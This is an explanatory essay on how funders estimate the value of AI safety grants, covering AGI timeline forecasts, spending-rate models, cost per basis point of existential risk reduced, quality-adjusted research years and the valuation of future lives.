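Here *n* is the number of years of failure so far, and 1 in *X* is the chance of success in the first year that someone in 1956 should have estimated. Davidson's central value for *X* was 300, based on how often ambitious research fields reach their goals. With 64 years of failure by 2020 and 16 years left until the end of 2036, the chance of AGI by then is 16 ÷ (300 + 64 + 16), or about 4%. An *X* of 100 gives 9%. The mathematician Laplace's classic rule for such problems assumes an even chance in the first year (*X* = 2) and gives 20%, but Davidson thought a 50% chance of AGI in 1956 was absurd.

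The formula also shows why decades of failure are only weak evidence that AGI is far off. Someone who gave the first year a 1 in 300 chance of success would, after 64 years of failure, still give the next year a 1 in 364 chance.

Research effort has grown quickly, so counting attempts by calendar year may miss most of them. When Davidson counted researchers' time instead of years, his central estimate for 2036 rose to 8%, and when he counted computation it rose to 15%. He chose weights by intuition, giving each of the three methods 30% and leaving 10% for AGI being impossible. This gave him an overall estimate of 8% by 2036, and he considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors* contrasts Davidson's approach with Cotra's, which involves working out which developments in AI matter most. Cotra used Davidson's result as a sanity check on her own, and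 8% is close enough to her 20% to pass. It is also close to the 10% that Open Philanthropy had been using since 2016.

In 2023 Davidson published a second model that, like Cotra's, compared the computation required with the computation available. He added a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research as they improve. The median moved ten years earlier, to 2043.

### How the forecasts have held up

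Cotra expected AI to improve mainly through larger training runs, and it did. She also came close on spending and on the price of computation. Her large mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), which draws on John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's second model. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. The real figure was about 200%, according to Epoch AI's data, so the computation needed for a given result halved roughly every seven and a half months.

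Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation required halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not directly optimise for a system nobody had built. Later work found that algorithms improve faster on hard problems than on easy ones, and the image task was an easy one. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

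"Effective compute" combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The two forecasters had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of more than 200 over five years. When Crox reran Davidson's second model with Epoch AI's figures, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

This supports the shorter timelines but tests only half of the model, because the data show how quickly developers gained effective compute, not how much a transformative model needs. Astral Codex Ten argues that the exact anchor matters little, because the very high and very low ones roughly cancel out, and keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the answer. This argument still assumes the brain is the right comparison.

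The original model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect, partly because Cotra used a distribution for the computation required but single values for the trends in price and algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this made the model overconfident. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040.

### Expectations in 2026

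Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that regularly revises its timelines. It forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

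Their main evidence is the evaluation group METR's measurement of the longest software tasks AI can complete, where length is the time a person would need. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months and now thinks it doubles every four. He also now believes an automated coder must handle tasks of one year rather than three, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The first revision follows from data, while the second is the kind of judgment Yudkowsky complained about.

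Some researchers at AI companies expect AI to automate AI research even sooner than Kokotajlo does, and they repeated those predictions publicly and privately in early 2026. He gave their predictions limited weight because many other researchers expect automation to take longer. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047.

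Published medians in late 2026 are still about two decades apart. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because an AI that can replace programmers may not be able to do every other job. But the range has moved much earlier since 2020. Cotra's forecast of 2053 seemed early to many people then, whereas dates after the 2040s now come mostly from people who expect current methods to hit a dead end, according to Astral Codex Ten.

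### How fast to spend

A funder who expects AGI in the 2050s can invest the money and wait for better ideas, while one who expects it by 2030 has little time to wait. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a model to find the best rate of spending.

They imagined one funder who controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research into making AGI safe and some on gaining influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence build up over time, lose some of their value as they go out of date, and together determine how prepared the world is. The model looks for the spending schedule that maximises this total:

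> for every future year, added together: probability that AGI arrives in that year × probability that it goes well, given how prepared the world is by then × discount

The discount of 2% a year allows for other disasters that would make the work irrelevant. The table gives the average share of its capital the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
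|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year. The loss from spending too slowly depended heavily on timelines. The best schedule did 39% better than spending a steady 4% a year with a 2030 median and medium difficulty, but less than 2% better with a 2050 median and a hard problem.

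Cook and Corlouer assumed that doubling a year's research budget produces only about 1.23 times as much progress, which favours spreading the money over many years. They also assumed that the funder's capital was growing by 20% a year, which favours waiting. But short timelines favour spending sooner, since money left over when AGI arrives can no longer serve its purpose.

The probability of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps a lot in the middle of the curve but little at either end. This is why the hardest problem calls for the fastest spending if AGI is close, since the funder has to move quickly towards the steep part of the curve, and the slowest if AGI is decades away, since the funder does better by saving until it can afford to get there.

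The model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* has about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook supplied the estimates and said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The authors thought the model's biggest weakness was its poor treatment of research that other people would do anyway. In the forum discussion, one reader thought 2% was far too high for the risk of other disasters. The reader also found it odd that spending peaked after the year in which AGI was most likely to arrive, and asked whether this was a reason to reject the model.

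Cook and Corlouer's estimate that the effective altruism movement had $32 billion available was out of date almost immediately. Just over half of that money belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which went bankrupt the month after they published. They had assumed that capital would grow smoothly, with no chance of a sudden loss.

In a rival model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even with short timelines. When addressing whether short timelines call for faster spending, its author answered, "Yes. Maybe. If this model is correct. Which it's not." The recommended rate rises in both models when AGI looks closer, but for a funder who expects AGI around 2030, one model's rate is up to seven times the other's. Together, the models give some support for spending faster as timelines shorten,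 but very little for any particular percentage.

### Weighting scenarios by influence

Timelines also affect which future a grant should prepare for. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives early and an 80% chance that it arrives late, and that a dollar would do five times as much good in the early case:

> early: 20% × 5 = 1.0
>
> late: 80% × 1 = 0.8

A dollar aimed at the early scenario does 25% more expected good than one aimed at the later scenario. The early scenario is only a quarter as likely, but a dollar would do five times as much good in it. If it would do less than four times as much good, the later scenario would be the better target.

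Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to expect such a difference. If AGI comes early, fewer people will have had time to work on safety, so each contribution will be a larger share of the total work. In his main model, if one problem will receive a tenth as much effort as another, an extra dollar spent on it achieves ten times as much.

He called arrival by about 2035 early and arrival in the following fifty years late, and asked a few colleagues for estimates. In their median estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, which is close to the odds in the example. They also thought that present-day work would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early case as to the late one, and that the late case would eventually attract ten times as much effort. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and by 10 gives 3.3. By these estimates, work on early arrival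 was about three times as valuable as work on late arrival.

Cotton-Barratt's other model assumed that work done now draws in more people, who then draw in others. A late arrival gives today's efforts more time to multiply, so the ratio fell to 0.66, in favour of the late scenario. One colleague expected the late scenario to attract only 1.4 times the effort, instead of ten times, and using that estimate with the other medians unchanged would reverse the main model's result, giving a ratio of 0.46. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither scenario was worth vastly more than the other, and leaned slightly towards giving early arrival more attention than it was getting.

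Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note presented as rough, makes the opposite case for funders. It compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027 with the same event by 2035 or 2045. People who already know the field may have the most influence if the date is 2027, because they can start work immediately. Money is harder to use at short notice, because building organisations and training researchers takes time. A funder with until 2035 might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research alongside humans.

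Forethought also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if automation came by 2035 than if it came by 2027, mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. On those figures, a grant aimed at 2027 has to reduce takeover risk 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as one aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable, before the funder considers which date is more likely.

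## Estimating how much a grant reduces the risk

The fraction of the risk that a grant removes is the least well supported of the four inputs, but funders still need a figure for it. Open Philanthropy said its staff working on global catastrophic risks often asked how much a grant would reduce the risk. Most of the detailed public estimates have come from outside the large funders. Expressed as the cost of removing one basis point of risk, they range from about $33,000 to $20 billion.

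### Why a trial cannot settle it

Researchers test malaria nets by giving them to randomly chosen villages and comparing deaths there with deaths in villages that got none. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Nuño Sempere (2026) points out that nobody can run such a test for existential risk interventions, because it would take several copies of the world. Sempere, a forecaster, wrote the analysis for the charity adviser SoGive some years before publishing it.

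Even if researchers could run trials on copies of the world, the effects of grants would be too small to detect in practice. The hypothetical $1 million grant in the first section lowers a 10% risk to 9.999%. A trial would need roughly 14 billion worlds in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

A trial can measure outcomes that follow more directly from the grant. A fellowship could compare the applicants just above its bar with those just below it, and a funder of lobbying could compare the laws that pass in different places. Most projects have too few cases for this, though a fellowship might pool several years of applicants. Even a good result would show only that the fellowship turns people into safety researchers. How much those researchers lower the risk would still be a matter of opinion.

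Sempere accepts that a direct estimate of risk reduction reflects the estimator's beliefs and may not convince anyone else. If the method is pushed far enough, he writes, "you yourself might not trust the estimates you have produced".

### Following one route from money to safety

A bottom-up estimate follows a single path from a grant to lower risk and assigns a number to each step. An early example is *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* (2011), a LessWrong post based on an evening's discussion at a "Rationality Minicamp". Its model assumes that one researcher, drawn at random from the field, will have the insight that makes AGI possible, and that humanity will survive if and only if that researcher takes safety seriously. In this model, a donor can improve the odds by funding good safety papers in the journals that AI researchers read.

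> risk reduction per dollar = risk from AI × share of researchers whom 100 papers would persuade ÷ (100 × cost of one paper)

The post puts the risk at 10%, the persuadable share at 30% and the cost of a paper at $100,000, about what a year of a graduate student's time costs. On these figures, $10 million would buy 100 papers and remove three percentage points of existential risk (0.1 × 0.3), at about $33,000 per basis point. That is a reduction of 3 billionths per dollar. The post multiplies this by 7 billion people and reports "a little over two" lives saved per dollar, but the correct product is 21.

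The result made the post's author suspicious. Promoting safety would be an extraordinary bargain unless the model had left out a factor of at least a thousand, and the author couldn't find one.

Yudkowsky objected that caring about safety does not give a researcher the ability to build a safe AI, which might need a completely different design. Persuasion might at most make the researcher give up, he argued, and then the next one in line would build the dangerous system. Another commenter thought it was too generous to treat the first project to finish as a random draw, because projects that cut corners on safety move faster and are more likely to finish first. A third wondered what an eleventh paper warning that AGI is dangerous could add to the first ten.

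One participant's summary of the evening included a tenfold penalty and a 10% to 50% chance that being safety-conscious works. Those two corrections alone divide the estimate by 20 to 100, leaving 0.2 to 1 life per dollar.

Most of these objections add a step that the model skipped, and few dispute the post's numbers. Skipping a step treats it as certain to succeed, which makes the estimate too high, the reverse of the multiple stage fallacy. The model also left out a benefit. Several readers thought the main value of persuading academics was that some would start working on the problem themselves, which would help even if none of them ever built AGI.

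### Dividing up the whole field's effect

A top-down estimate starts with everything the field has achieved and works out one person's or one dollar's share. Sempere prefers this method because a single researcher's effect is too small for anyone to have a feel for it, while the effect of the whole field is large enough to argue about. He used these ranges:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk removed by the AI safety community | 0.01% | 2% |
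| People in the community | 300 | 10,000 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 | $150,000 |
| Average years worked so far | 3 | 7 |

Multiplying the last three inputs gives the total cost of the community's work, and dividing that total by the first input gives the cost per basis point of risk reduction. Sempere's simulation gave a cost between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion, with a median of $27 million.

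Sempere based the headcount on a 2022 estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that between 100 and 800 people worked full-time on AI safety. He extended the range to allow for growth and for relevant research that goes by other names. He had no data for the range of risk removed. He thought the effect was not completely insignificant, felt sure that it was below 5%, and chose 2% as a reasonable maximum. SoGive's editors suspected that the true figure could be higher.

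The price also depends on how the simulation's results are summarized. The median is $27 million per basis point, but the mean is $94 billion, because in some runs the community achieved almost nothing and each basis point became extremely expensive. A funder who goes by expected value should instead average the risk reduction per dollar, which counts a run where the money achieves nothing as zero. That average is 0.136 basis points per $1 million, or $7.4 million per basis point.

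*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, divides the field's effect by the number of researchers. Its author spent a couple of hours on a deliberately low estimate and a middle one:

| | Low | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the field's work succeeds | 1% | 50% |
| Reduction in risk if it does | 1% | 5% |
| Researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 |
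| Years of research | 20 | 5 |
| Years of life at stake | 83 billion | 500 billion |
| Work needed to save one life | 1 year | 5 minutes |

If a year of a researcher's time costs $100,000, the middle estimate comes to $5 million per basis point and the low estimate to $20 billion. The calculation has no separate figure for how likely extinction is, so the 1% and 5% must mean percentage points. If the 5% instead meant 5% of a 10% risk, the cost per basis point would be ten times higher.

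Both models estimate an average effect, but the funding formula requires the marginal effect. Jordan Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022) had likewise divided the field's effect by its headcount. A commenter objected that this gives newcomers too much credit, because a field of 500 people is probably much more than half as likely to avert disaster as a field of 1,000.

The average can also understate what a grant achieves. Sempere argues that much of a field's impact may come from a few outstanding people, and that a selective programme such as MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors, may find more of them. Money spent there could do better than the average even though it arrives late. A reader of the April 2026 post asked whether most "AI safety researchers" actually work on the safety of current products. The author replied that anyone who thinks only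 200 of the roughly 2,000 do worthwhile work can adjust the headcount. But that adjustment helps only a funder who can identify those 200, because funding all 2,000 gives the original average.

### A worked $1 million grant

Estimating a marginal effect from an average one requires an assumption about how quickly returns diminish. The usual assumption is logarithmic returns, meaning that every doubling of effort removes the same share of the risk. This suits problems of unknown difficulty. If nobody knows whether a problem needs a hundred, a thousand or ten thousand researcher-years, going from 100 to 200 is about as likely to solve it as going from 1,000 to 2,000, and takes a tenth of the additional work.

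All the inputs in this example are invented:

> probability of an AI catastrophe: 10%
>
> the field's spending this year: $200 million
>
> share of the risk that doubling this year's spending would remove: 2%

A $1 million grant multiplies the year's spending by 1.005. The base-2 logarithm of 1.005 is 0.0072, so the grant amounts to 0.72% of a doubling.

> 0.1 × 0.02 × log₂(1.005) = 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.0072 = 0.0000144

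The grant lowers the risk by about 0.14 basis points, at about $7 million per basis point. Whether that is a good price depends on what a basis point is worth and what other grants cost. The similarity to Sempere's figure of $7.4 million is a coincidence.

The $200 million needed for a doubling would buy 20 basis points of risk reduction at an average of $10 million each. The first million would buy risk reduction at a lower price because returns fall as spending grows. Under this rule, the price of the next basis point rises in proportion to the field's spending. Manifund's totals for the main funders grow about 3.3-fold between 2025 and 2026, so if nothing else had changed, a dollar at the 2026 spending level would achieve about 30% as much as at the 2025 level. But researchers can now study far more capable systems, which may make each dollar of research more productive.

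The result also depends on what is being doubled. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), a calculator by a student at the University of Pennsylvania, uses the same logarithmic form but applies it to all the research ever done, not one year's spending. If the field in the example had spent $1 billion over its history, $1 million would be 0.1% of that total, instead of 0.5% of one year's spending. With the same 2% per doubling, the grant would do a fifth as much good.

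The calculator assumes that each doubling removes 5% of the risk. The student took this figure from a forum comment suggesting 5% to 10%, and wrote that nobody had measured it. According to the student, this assumption largely determines whether the estimated risk reduction from the whole field is 0.03 or 3 percentage points.

The student also wrongly attributed the 0.75% risk of catastrophe used in the calculations to the forecasting group Samotsvety. In May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its estimate was 25%, about 33 times higher. The student could not say where the 0.75% had come from and stopped endorsing the default results, except as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

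When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, launched its Cross-Cause Fund in May 2026, it had to estimate how quickly returns diminish as a grantmaker receives more money. The fund pools donations and divides them among grantmakers in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, including Longview's AI fund. Its model allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million. After each step, the estimated value of giving more to the grantmaker that received the money falls, because its best opportunities tend to get funded first. Rethink Priorities bases the rate of decline on its own assessments and on the views of outside experts and the funds' managers. This avoids applying a single formula to every field, but it relies partly on managers' judgments of how well they themselves would spend more money.

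### Counting researchers instead of risk

A funder can also measure something a programme produces directly, rather than estimate risk. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, commissioned models that count "quality-adjusted research years", or QARYs. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines one QARY as a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which aims to make AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

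The simplest case is an imaginary $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and 58 working years after graduation. Without the programme, they would study something irrelevant to safety. The benefit is 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

The full model adds the chances of getting into a good PhD programme and finding a research job, along with weights for different roles. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of a scientist. The model also adjusts for ability, for the relevance of each person's research with and without the programme, and for people leaving the field. It discounts future research by 20% a year, on the reasoning that young fields grow quickly and early work influences later work. A year of research done eight years from now therefore counts as about a sixth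 of a year done today.

These adjustments change the estimate considerably. For a programme of undergraduate research stipends, the estimate was 560 QARYs per $1 million when the model included only costs and participant numbers. Including career prospects raised it to 2,600, and adding ability and relevance raised it to 18,000. Accounting for discounting, productivity and departures then cut it to 340.

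| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

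The estimate that one scientist can produce 84 QARYs in a year assumes that the scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. A reader who searched the published code found every ability setting at 1 and asked where the tenfold ability factor came from. Without that factor, funding the scientist would yield about 17 QARYs per $1 million, slightly less than the summer course.

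Reasonable disagreement about which research matters could change a programme's estimated benefit by a factor of a thousand. The ranking of similar programmes is more reliable, because many errors affect all of them alike. The final adjustments divided the estimates for the stipends and the summer course by about 50 and the estimate for the Atlas Fellowship by about 70, so their order stayed the same. The student group is an exception because it includes PhD students who will produce research sooner. It ranks first if future research is heavily discounted and joint last if future research is hardly discounted.

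Comparisons between different kinds of programme are much less reliable. In its figures for professional events, the Center credited a $5,200 social at a machine learning conference with 29,000 QARYs per $1 million, about 170 times as many as funding the scientist. Nearly all of that comes from assuming that many established researchers would shift their interests very slightly towards safety, a change too small for any survey of attendees to detect reliably.

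QARYs work best for choosing between two ways of producing researchers. They give no value to the work of a politician or lobbyist. To compare a student group with a policy campaign or a pandemic grant, a funder still has to estimate how much one QARY lowers the risk.

### Sharing the credit

Suppose the $1 million in the worked example comes from two funders, and the project would have failed if either had withheld its $500,000. If each funder therefore claims the full 0.14 basis points, they count the benefit twice, and each believes it paid $3.5 million per basis point when the actual cost was $7 million.

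The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit in economics, averages what each contributor adds on joining over every possible order of joining. Here each funder gets half the credit. Sempere calls Shapley values even less attainable than randomized trials, since they require knowing what would have happened without each combination of contributors. As a rough substitute, he shrinks an estimate in proportion to the number of people the result depended on.

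Sometimes another funder would have paid the whole cost of a grant anyway. The grant's real effect is then whatever that funder does with the money it saves. Little is lost if the money goes to another AI safety grant of nearly the same quality, but if it goes to something unrelated, the first funder has in effect paid for that instead. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* notes that there is little data on what other funders would have done and that its model does not capture these effects well. It says they probably matter more in well-funded fields, where several funders may be interested in the same grant.

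Estimates also give funders a reason to wait. As Sempere describes it, when two funders rank the same project first, the one that holds back may see the other pay for it and can then spend its own money elsewhere. If both hold back, a project that each thinks is the best available may go unfunded.

The same question arises for people. The Pennsylvania student assumed that 30% of a new researcher's work would not have happened otherwise, and called the number a judgment call. The student supported it with MATS figures showing that applications were growing 1.8-fold a year and the number of working researchers only 1.25-fold. But those figures could equally support a lower percentage, because when more people apply for each place, any one of them may be easier to replace.

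### Grants that raise the risk

Safety work could also make a catastrophe more likely. The most common worry is that it speeds up AI development. *When is AI safety research harmful* describes one way this could happen. Research that makes AI do what people want also makes it more useful, so companies deploy it sooner or deploy systems they would otherwise have held back. If safety is very hard, a system that looks safe enough to deploy is probably still dangerous. The danger is smaller if safety failures come in degrees, because then every improvement helps somewhat. Highly theoretical research is more likely to be work that nobody else was planning to do.

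Sempere describes a second way that safety work could increase risk, which is by drawing attention to AI. Warnings that AI could become extremely powerful also give ambitious people a reason to build it. He points out that the rationality community, the movement around LessWrong from which much early AI safety work came, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that their success drew in competitors. Even so, his top-down model counts only the benefits of the community's work. Its range for risk removed starts at 0.01%, so no run of the simulation can show the community doing harm.

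The worked example gives a rough estimate of how much acceleration would cancel a grant's benefit. Suppose, as another invented input, that losing a year of preparation would raise the risk by 20 basis points, as much as doubling the year's spending would lower it. The $1 million grant removes 0.14 basis points, so it would do no net good if it brought advanced AI forward by about two and a half days. If all of the field's $200 million a year had the same effect per dollar, it would bring advanced AI forward by about 17 months each year. That rate seems implausible for the average grant, but not for the occasional piece of research that turns out to make AI much easier to sell.

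The student's calculator originally left out the possibility that safety research does harm, and a commenter called this its biggest gap. The commenter believed that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to commercialise, and suspected that work on current models was crowding out more important long-term research. The student suggested adding a 10% chance that safety research raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, which would reduce the expected benefit by only a fifth. The commenter was not sure this was the right fix, and thought it more important that people entering the field have a theory of why earlier work had done harm and how they would avoid doing the same.

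Rethink Priorities' 2023 cross-cause model includes the chance that a project backfires as a standard part of the estimate. The model randomly draws 150,000 sets of inputs from ranges the user can change. For each set, it randomly determines whether the project works, does nothing or makes matters worse. According to a commenter on the student's post, the default settings give a small AI project a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if it does have one, a 70% chance that the effect is good.

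About 2.5% of runs lower the risk and 1.1% raise it. If the good and bad effects are equally large, counting the bad ones cuts the expected benefit by 43%. If the bad effects are more than about 2.3 times as large as the good ones, the project does more harm than good on average. Another commenter on the student's post disagreed that most work has no effect, arguing that even worthless research does harm by drawing attention away from better work.

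When Rethink Priorities included a long future in the model, the average over 150,000 runs was positive in some simulations and negative in others, because a few runs in which a project saved or destroyed an enormous future outweighed all the rest. The average stabilized only after billions of runs. Even then, its sign could depend on correlations between the inputs, which the model draws independently. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects are more likely to backfire in the same scenarios in which humanity would spread fastest through space, their expected value could be hugely negative.

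The model's default values for a large project are a 0.6% reduction in existential risk at a cost of $8 billion to $20 billion. Sempere gives this as $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. If the 0.6% means percentage points, the correct figure is $133 million to $333 million per basis point, roughly 80 times higher.

Sempere suggests three ways for a funder to respond to the chance that its grants do harm. It can stick to work that seems unlikely to backfire, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), though this does not prevent the harm done by drawing attention to AI. It can accept some chance of a bad outcome and lower its estimate accordingly. Or it can decide that AI already gets so much attention that a little more makes no difference, even if drawing attention to it was a mistake in the past.

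In a discussion of the Cross-Cause Fund, Rethink Priorities' staff explained that a highly risk-averse donor who gives even 1% weight to the distant future might avoid some catastrophic-risk funds because they might raise existential risk. The Cross-Cause Fund's model does not yet distinguish between extra money that is less likely to succeed and extra money that is more likely to backfire. The difference could be large for AI policy, because several grantees often lobby the same governments and one group's mistake can damage the others' prospects.

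## Valuing the reduction and setting a funding bar

The example grant in the previous section reduced risk at a cost of about $7 million per basis point. Published figures for what a basis point is worth, or what a funder should pay for one, range from about $5 million to hundreds of billions of dollars. Much of the spread comes from people answering different questions.

### Counting only people alive today

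About 8 billion people are alive, so reducing extinction risk by one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation. This calculation treats every catastrophe as extinction, as most of the calculations below do. A future in which AI takes control but leaves people alive would need a separate valuation.

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, put a dollar value on such a reduction without counting anyone not yet born. US government agencies value an American life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. Removing a 1% chance of death is therefore worth:

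> $10 million × 1% = $100,000 per person

That is more than a year of US output per person (about $85,000). Spread over the ten or twenty years in which the danger might arrive, it comes to roughly 5% to 10% of income a year. Jones considered 1% conservative compared with the survey by Grace and colleagues. He also noted that Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though he doubted this was the ideal amount.

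By the same reasoning, a basis point is worth $1,000 to each American, or about $340 billion to the country. A commenter on *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* made a similar calculation and got about half as much. They thought a one-percentage-point reduction would pass a government cost-benefit test at any price up to $16.5 trillion, or $165 billion per basis point.

These figures set the most that a reduction could be worth paying for. They don't show that anyone can buy it at that price, so Jones built a model that includes the effectiveness of spending. In his baseline case the risk is 1%, money can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part:

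> remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of years' worth of GDP spent

In the model, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was low or money did little to reduce it.

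The recommended spending looks far too high on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and reduce risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to include ten years of spending in the effect but only one year in the cost. If both covered the same period, the best choice in the baseline case would be to spend nothing, because even the first dollar would return only about 40 cents. Spending a full year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and reduce risk by a quarter of a percentage point, worth $25,000.

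The $10 million valuation still holds despite this problem, but the result now depends almost entirely on how effective the spending is. Jones's baseline implies a cost of more than $1 trillion per basis point, while Sempere's median for AI safety research was $27 million, about 40,000 times lower. If a basis point is worth $340 billion to Americans, the spending is well worth it at Sempere's figure but not at Jones's. Jones chose his effectiveness figure as a plausible midpoint and had no data to estimate it from.

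Jones also gives a shortcut that avoids the full model. If spending 1% more lowers the risk by one ten-thousandth of its current level, which he considers a cautious guess, the best total to spend is 0.01 × 1% × $10 million, or $1,000 per person. For the United States that is $340 billion, or $34 billion a year over ten years, about 18 times what Manifund expects the main AI safety funders to give in 2026. This supports his view that the world spends too little on the problem, unless his guess about effectiveness is much too high.

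### Counting future people

When Jones added a single future generation as large as the present one, the value of survival tripled. Philosophers have looked much further ahead, and Thorstad (2023) collects several of their estimates in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. The table adds what a one-basis-point reduction in risk would be worth if humanity faced no other risks.

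| Future | Total lives | Lives per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people per century on Earth for a million years (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁴ | 10 billion |
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years (Bostrom) | 10¹⁶ | 1 trillion |
| Settling the solar system (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10²⁷ | 10²³ |
| Settling the Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10³⁶ | 10³² |

Bostrom called his scenario conservative and concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives. Even with the smallest future in the table, a one-basis-point reduction is worth 12,500 times as much as it would be if only people alive today counted. The hypothetical grant in the first section, which saved present lives at $12.50 each, would save future lives at a tenth of a cent each.

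The results become hard to take seriously when estimates assume many more future lives. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* multiplies a typical funding bar by a future of 1.4 × 10⁵² lives and gets 3 × 10³⁹ lives saved per dollar. As the title suggests, its author presents the calculation to question it.

Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate of any of Carlsmith's reviewers, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, but he objects to Bostrom's arithmetic. Bostrom multiplies as if humanity faced the risk only once and, having survived it, were sure to last the whole billion years. But humanity could go extinct in any century. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting ten million centuries, it would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. Several well-known estimates of this century's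 risk are 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. A seemingly tiny reduction in risk over the whole future would therefore require an enormous fall in the risk per century, mostly in centuries that nobody alive can influence.

Thorstad instead asks what it is worth to lower the risk in this century and leave later centuries as they were. Suppose that each century has the same risk *r* and that each one humanity survives is worth *v*. If humanity gets through this century, it gains *v* for certain, then another *v* with probability 1 − *r*, another with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The sum is *v* ÷ *r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so:

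> value of the cut = (*f* × *r*) × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, and eliminating it is worth one century, whether the risk was 20% or 1%. A higher risk means there is more to remove, but also that humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway, and these two effects cancel out.

A basis point is a fixed amount of risk rather than a fraction of it, so its value does depend on *r*. With 10 billion lives per century, a one-basis-point reduction saves 5 million lives if the risk is 20% every century and 100 million if it is 1%. Both figures exceed the 800,000 when counting only people alive today, but are far below the 10 billion in the first row of the table.

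Thorstad applied this reasoning to a published biosecurity estimate, in which Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by a relative 1%. In the most favourable of their three models, saving a year of life cost between 13 cents and $5. Including a 20% total risk per century raised this to between $50 and $200. Assuming that the money reduces risk only in the present century raised it again, to between $250 and $1,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so the two corrections together make biosecurity more expensive than those charities instead of far cheaper. If the total risk is 1%, biosecurity costs $50 or less per year of life and remains cheaper.

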